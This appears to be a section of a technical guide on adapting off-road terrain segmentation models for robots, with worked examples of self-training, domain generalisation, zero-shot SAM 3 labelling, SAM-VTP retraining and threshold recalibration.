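A robot can record hours of video in a day, but nobody has time to label it. Self-training uses the model's own predictions as labels:

1. A copy of the model, called the teacher, labels the unlabelled frames.
2. The software keeps only the labels with high confidence, for example above 0.9. These are the pseudo-labels.
3. A second copy, the student, trains on the original labelled images and on altered versions of the new frames, with the pseudo-labels as targets.
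4. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The last step is an exponential moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

With $m = 0.999$, the teacher's starting weights still make up half of the average after about 690 steps, so a few bad batches can't change the pseudo-labels much.

Self-training works if most pseudo-labels are correct. On Freiburg Forest, Humblot-Renaux's Cityscapes model gave most of the grass the same label as the trail. If the model was confident about those pixels, self-training would mainly train the student model to label grass as trail, and a stricter confidence threshold wouldn't help.

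γ-SSL reduces this risk without labels by training only on the pixels it marks as certain. A team can also continue training the encoder on the unlabelled video as a masked autoencoder. This step uses no classes, so it can't reinforce a wrong one, but the team still needs labelled images to train the decoder afterwards.

A small labelled set helps more than either. If the team first fine-tunes the model on some labelled trail images, the teacher starts with fewer systematic errors, and the team can use the remaining labelled images to check whether self-training is making the model better or worse.

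### Training for unseen scenes

Domain generalisation prepares a model for places that nobody has recorded yet. The simplest method is to vary the appearance of the training images. For example, software can give an image the brightness and contrast of another:

$$x' = \sigma'\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

Here $x$ is a pixel value, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the original image, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are the new ones. For example, if the original image has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30, and the new style has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 15, a pixel value of 150 becomes 95. The label stays the same, so the model learns to depend less on absolute brightness. Networks can apply the same formula to their internal features.

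*How to Relieve Distribution Shifts in Semantic Segmentation for Off-Road Environments* (2026) uses style expansion of this kind to handle scenes that differ from the training data and images that rough terrain has corrupted. Such methods can make a familiar surface look darker or browner, but they can't teach a model about leaf litter or mud if no training image shows it.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OT-Drive*, take a different approach. Their network labels each pixel as traversable or not, using a camera image and a map of surface directions computed from depth data. It works in three main steps:

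1. Three small classifiers estimate the weather, the time of day and the type of road. If the probabilities are 0.8 for snow, 0.9 for night and 0.5 for a dirt road, the combination "snowy dirt road at night" gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, even if the training images contain no such scene.
2. A pretrained language encoder has turned a description of every combination into a list of features. The weighted average gives two reference points for the current scene, one for traversable ground and one for everything else.
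3. The network matches the camera features and the surface features to these two points, then averages the results.

The matching uses optimal transport, which minimises the total mismatch while giving each reference point a fixed share of the image. Suppose there are four image positions, and the reference points "traversable" and "not traversable" must each receive two. Three positions match "traversable" best, with mismatches of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, against 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 for "not traversable". The fourth matches "not traversable" best. One of the three has to switch, and switching the third adds the least to the total mismatch, 0.1, so it is assigned to "not traversable". The actual method allows partial assignments.

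The table gives mIoU in percent. "Unknown" scenes have a combination of weather, time and road type that the training images lack. The last two columns use nearly the same ORAD-3D test images.

| Network | ORFD, known scenes | ORFD, unknown scenes | Trained on ORFD, tested on ORAD-3D | Trained and tested on ORAD-3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92.25 | 68.42 | 85.57 | 87.86 |
| M2F2-Net | 91.31 | 69.01 | 85.87 | 89.09 |
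| ROD, camera only | 93.73 | 88.81 | 79.97 | 75.92 |
| OT-Drive | 95.42 | 95.16 | 89.74 | 90.75 |

On ORFD, OT-Drive lost only 0.3 points in unknown scenes, while OFF-Net lost almost 24. But ORFD has only two unknown scenes, with about 700 images in total, so one unusual road could account for much of the difference. On ORAD-3D, which has four unknown scenes, OT-Drive lost 1.0 point and OFF-Net lost 2.5.

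Most of the gain came from the scene descriptions. Adding them to a plain version of the network raised mIoU in the unknown ORFD scenes from 73.06% to 94.09%. Optimal transport added 0.06 points, and estimating the three attributes separately added another point.

OT-Drive lost only about one point when it moved from ORFD to ORAD-3D, whereas networks trained on RELLIS-3D did very badly on RUGD. The main reason is probably that OT-Drive's task has only two classes, so labelling a bush as a tree is not an error. ORFD and ORAD-3D may also be unusually alike, since Chen Min, one of OT-Drive's researchers, led the work on both. ROD did better on ORAD-3D after training on ORFD than after training on ORAD-3D itself, which suggests that the baselines were not all trained equally well.

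Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only combine conditions from a fixed list. A trail under fresh leaf fall would therefore have to match some mixture of the listed weather and road types. After optimisation, the network runs at 21 frames a second on an Nvidia T4 graphics card.

### Pretrained models without new labels

Some large vision models accept text prompts, so a builder can have them look for "dirt" or "bush" without training them on either. *Improving Zero-shot 3D Semantic Mapping in Offroad with Geometric Priors* tested several of these models on RELLIS-3D and on WildScenes, a dataset of Australian forest trails. It gave each model the class names and transferred the results to lidar points up to 25 metres away.

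SAM 3 did best, with an mIoU of 28.1% on RELLIS-3D and 47.9% on WildScenes. These scores can't be ranked against ProGRess's because they cover points in a 3D map and exclude sky and, on RELLIS-3D, also people and vehicles. The accuracy of 80.5% on the forest trails is still high for a model that used no labels from them.

SAM 3 distinguished poorly between types of plants. On RELLIS-3D, its IoU was 68.8% for trees but 7.2% for bushes. The method therefore adds two lidar measurements, elevation and sphericity. Elevation is a point's height above the lowest point within half a metre. Sphericity is near 0 for flat or thin shapes and higher for scattered ones such as foliage. For each class, the method takes the 5% of points where SAM 3's confidence is highest and records how often each combination of elevation and sphericity occurs. It then multiplies SAM 3's score for a class by that frequency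 raised to the power 0.25.

Suppose SAM 3 gives a point a score of 0.5 for grass and 0.3 for bush, but its shape is common for bushes (0.04) and rare for grass (0.002). The combined scores are 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.11 for grass and 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.13 for bush, so the label changes to bush.

With this correction, the IoU for bushes on RELLIS-3D rose from 7.2% to 49.4%, and the mIoU rose to 34.4%. On WildScenes, the IoU for dirt rose from 69.8% to 77.7%, but the mIoU rose by only 1.7 points. The IoU for logs fell slightly, to 34.9%, and the IoU for mud stayed at 0%. The results also depend on the chosen power. With a power of 1, the WildScenes mIoU fell to 37.8%, ten points below SAM 3 alone.

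Another approach uses a vision-language model to judge which areas are drivable. In *Visual Prompt Based Reasoning for Offroad Mapping and Navigation Using Multimodal LLMs*, Nasser, Abdel Madjid and colleagues (2026) use the segmentation model SAM 2 to divide the image into numbered regions. The vision-language model then lists the numbers of the drivable ones.

The IoU for drivable ground was 0.91 on ORFD and 0.81 on RUGD, compared with 0.79 and 0.64 for PathFormer, a trained network. On the low-resolution images of O2DTD, it was 0.35, compared with PathFormer's 0.90. The outputs also varied from run to run. The RUGD score is the best of five attempts, and a robot couldn't select the best attempt without the correct segmentation for comparison.

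In simulation, the language model did not recognise ditches as obstacles, and the vehicle got stuck on the way to one of three goals. From a starting point farther back, it reached that goal in two of five attempts. Dividing a frame into regions took 3.5 seconds, and the main language model, GPT-4o, took another 4 seconds. Nasser and colleagues reduce the delay by tracking the drivable region between queries to the model. Newer language models would probably make better choices, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 11 metres during a 7.5-second delay, so the method suits occasional checks better than steering.

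### Retraining a pretrained video model

In *SAM-VTP*, Hoefs, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SAM 2 to give each pixel a traversability score between 0 and 1. The fine-tuned model keeps SAM 2's memory of the seven most recent frames, so each prediction can use earlier views. It also receives the slope, roughness and height of the ground, computed from depth camera data.

The training images come from TartanGround, a simulated dataset that includes forests. Software computed the target values from the simulator's class labels and the shape of the ground, so nobody labelled pixels by hand. Compacted ground, for example, starts at 0.90 and dense low vegetation at 0.40, and slope or roughness lowers these values.

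The main comparison is with SAM-TP, a version of SAM 2 without memory or depth. SAM-TP had a binary IoU of 0.854 when retrained on the same data as SAM-VTP, which had 0.886. Without retraining, SAM-TP's published weights, trained on real images with different labels, had 0.678. Both versions of SAM-TP had the same network design, so starting from a large pretrained model isn't enough to make a task-specific version transfer.

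Adding depth improved accuracy more than adding memory did, and took 2 milliseconds a frame on the robot's small computer, compared with 15 for memory. Memory made predictions steadier than depth did, with its largest gains in vegetated scenes such as forest and marsh.

Hoefs and colleagues then tested each model on a small wheeled robot. On rough, overgrown ground, the planner found no feasible path in 20.6% of its cycles with SAM-TP and 3.0% with SAM-VTP. This means fewer stops, but SAM-VTP also marked almost three times as much of the image as traversable, and the result doesn't show that the extra ground was safe. A model that marked everything as traversable would always give the planner a path. The robot also got caught on tufts of grass, because its chassis was too low for some of the ground that either model marked as traversable. All the accuracy figures come from simulation, so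 how well SAM-VTP segments a real forest trail is unknown.

### A team with 200 labelled images and a day of video

Suppose a team has 200 images labelled by driveability level, 40 from each of five trails, and eight hours of unlabelled video from the same trails. At 10 frames a second, the video contains 288,000 frames, most of them nearly identical to the frames around them. Keeping one frame every two seconds leaves 14,400, taken about 3 metres apart at walking pace.

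The team should first test the models that need no further training: its current Cityscapes model, the weights that Pascual-Hernández and colleagues published, and SAM 3 with text prompts. At this stage, it can test them on all 200 images. If one of these models is good enough, the team can stop there and keep the labels for setting thresholds.

Otherwise, it can fine-tune a network with a DINOv2 backbone. With only 200 images, adding GOOSE and RUGD images makes sense, with their labels mapped to the three driveability levels. Pooling the data would give the trail images too little influence on training, since 120 trail images alongside 5,512 from RUGD make up only 2% of the total. Drawing a quarter of each batch from the trail images avoids this.

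To compare versions, the team trains on three trails, chooses the settings on a fourth and tests on the fifth, then rotates until each trail has been the test trail once. It leaves out the video from the test trail, because otherwise the result wouldn't show how the model copes with a new place. Suppose the severity-weighted errors come out as follows, with lower values better:

| Test trail | Frozen backbone | Whole network trained | Frozen backbone and self-training |
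|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Training the whole network did slightly better on three trails and much worse on the other two, so it is a poor choice for a robot that will visit new trails. Self-training improved results on four of the five trails, but trail 5 kept its average from improving. The team should look at the trail 5 images before deciding. If the pseudo-labels mark a wet ditch as trail, the team can label 20 more frames of ditches and repeat the self-training. If the team can't find the cause, the frozen backbone without self-training is safer, because its worst result is 0.30.

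For the final model, the team trains on four trails and keeps the fifth for setting thresholds. If the robot will only work on these five trails, it is reasonable to use all the video and to train the whole network, provided a test on a different day confirms the gain.

### Setting the thresholds again

Adaptation changes the model's confidence scores as well as its labels, so the old thresholds no longer catch the same share of errors. Suppose the original model mislabels 300 of 1,000 ground pixels, and a confidence threshold of 0.7 flags 180 of them. After fine-tuning, the model mislabels only 50, but it is more confident about them, and the same threshold flags 8. Unflagged errors fall from 120 to 42, but the share of errors flagged also falls, from 60% to 16%, so a planner that relies on these warnings will miss most of the remaining errors.

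In SAM-VTP's tests, the best threshold for separating traversable ground from the rest changed with retraining. It was 0.15 for the published SAM-TP weights and 0.5 for the same design retrained on TartanGround. Keeping the old threshold after retraining would have marked ground with a score of only 0.2 as traversable.

A model's predicted labels can also become more accurate while its calibration gets worse, which IoU alone would not show. When Hoefs and colleagues trained SAM-VTP on yes-or-no targets instead of graded ones, its binary IoU rose from 0.875 to 0.887, but its calibration error against the graded targets rose from 0.013 to 0.069.

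Self-training needs particular care because the model can become more confident in its errors during adaptation. Training the backbone also changes the features, so methods that measure distance in feature space need new class averages.

Thresholds must be set on images that were not used for training. In the example, the 40 images from the fifth trail are enough to fit a temperature, though they represent only one place. The team must also replay its familiar runs through the adapted model to set the alarm again, because the alarm's reference values came from the old model.

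### A new forest or season

An adapted model's new training distribution covers little beyond the trails and days in its images. If the team recorded its video in July, none of the 14,400 frames will show the bare branches, low sun and leaf litter of November. In Zurich, 16 days of spring growth were enough to worsen a trail-trained network's labels. A spruce plantation may differ from a beech wood just as much, even in the same month.

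The model therefore needs a new test at each new site and in each new season. A few dozen labelled images, taken before the robot drives there unsupervised, show whether errors have increased and whether the thresholds still flag them. The team can then add these images to the training set, as long as it keeps some for later testing.

Training on the new images alone is risky because a network can lose accuracy on conditions missing from them. A model updated only with November images may do worse the following July. The team should include earlier images in every training batch and test each update on all previous sites and seasons. It should also keep the previous model and its thresholds so it can revert if an update fails.
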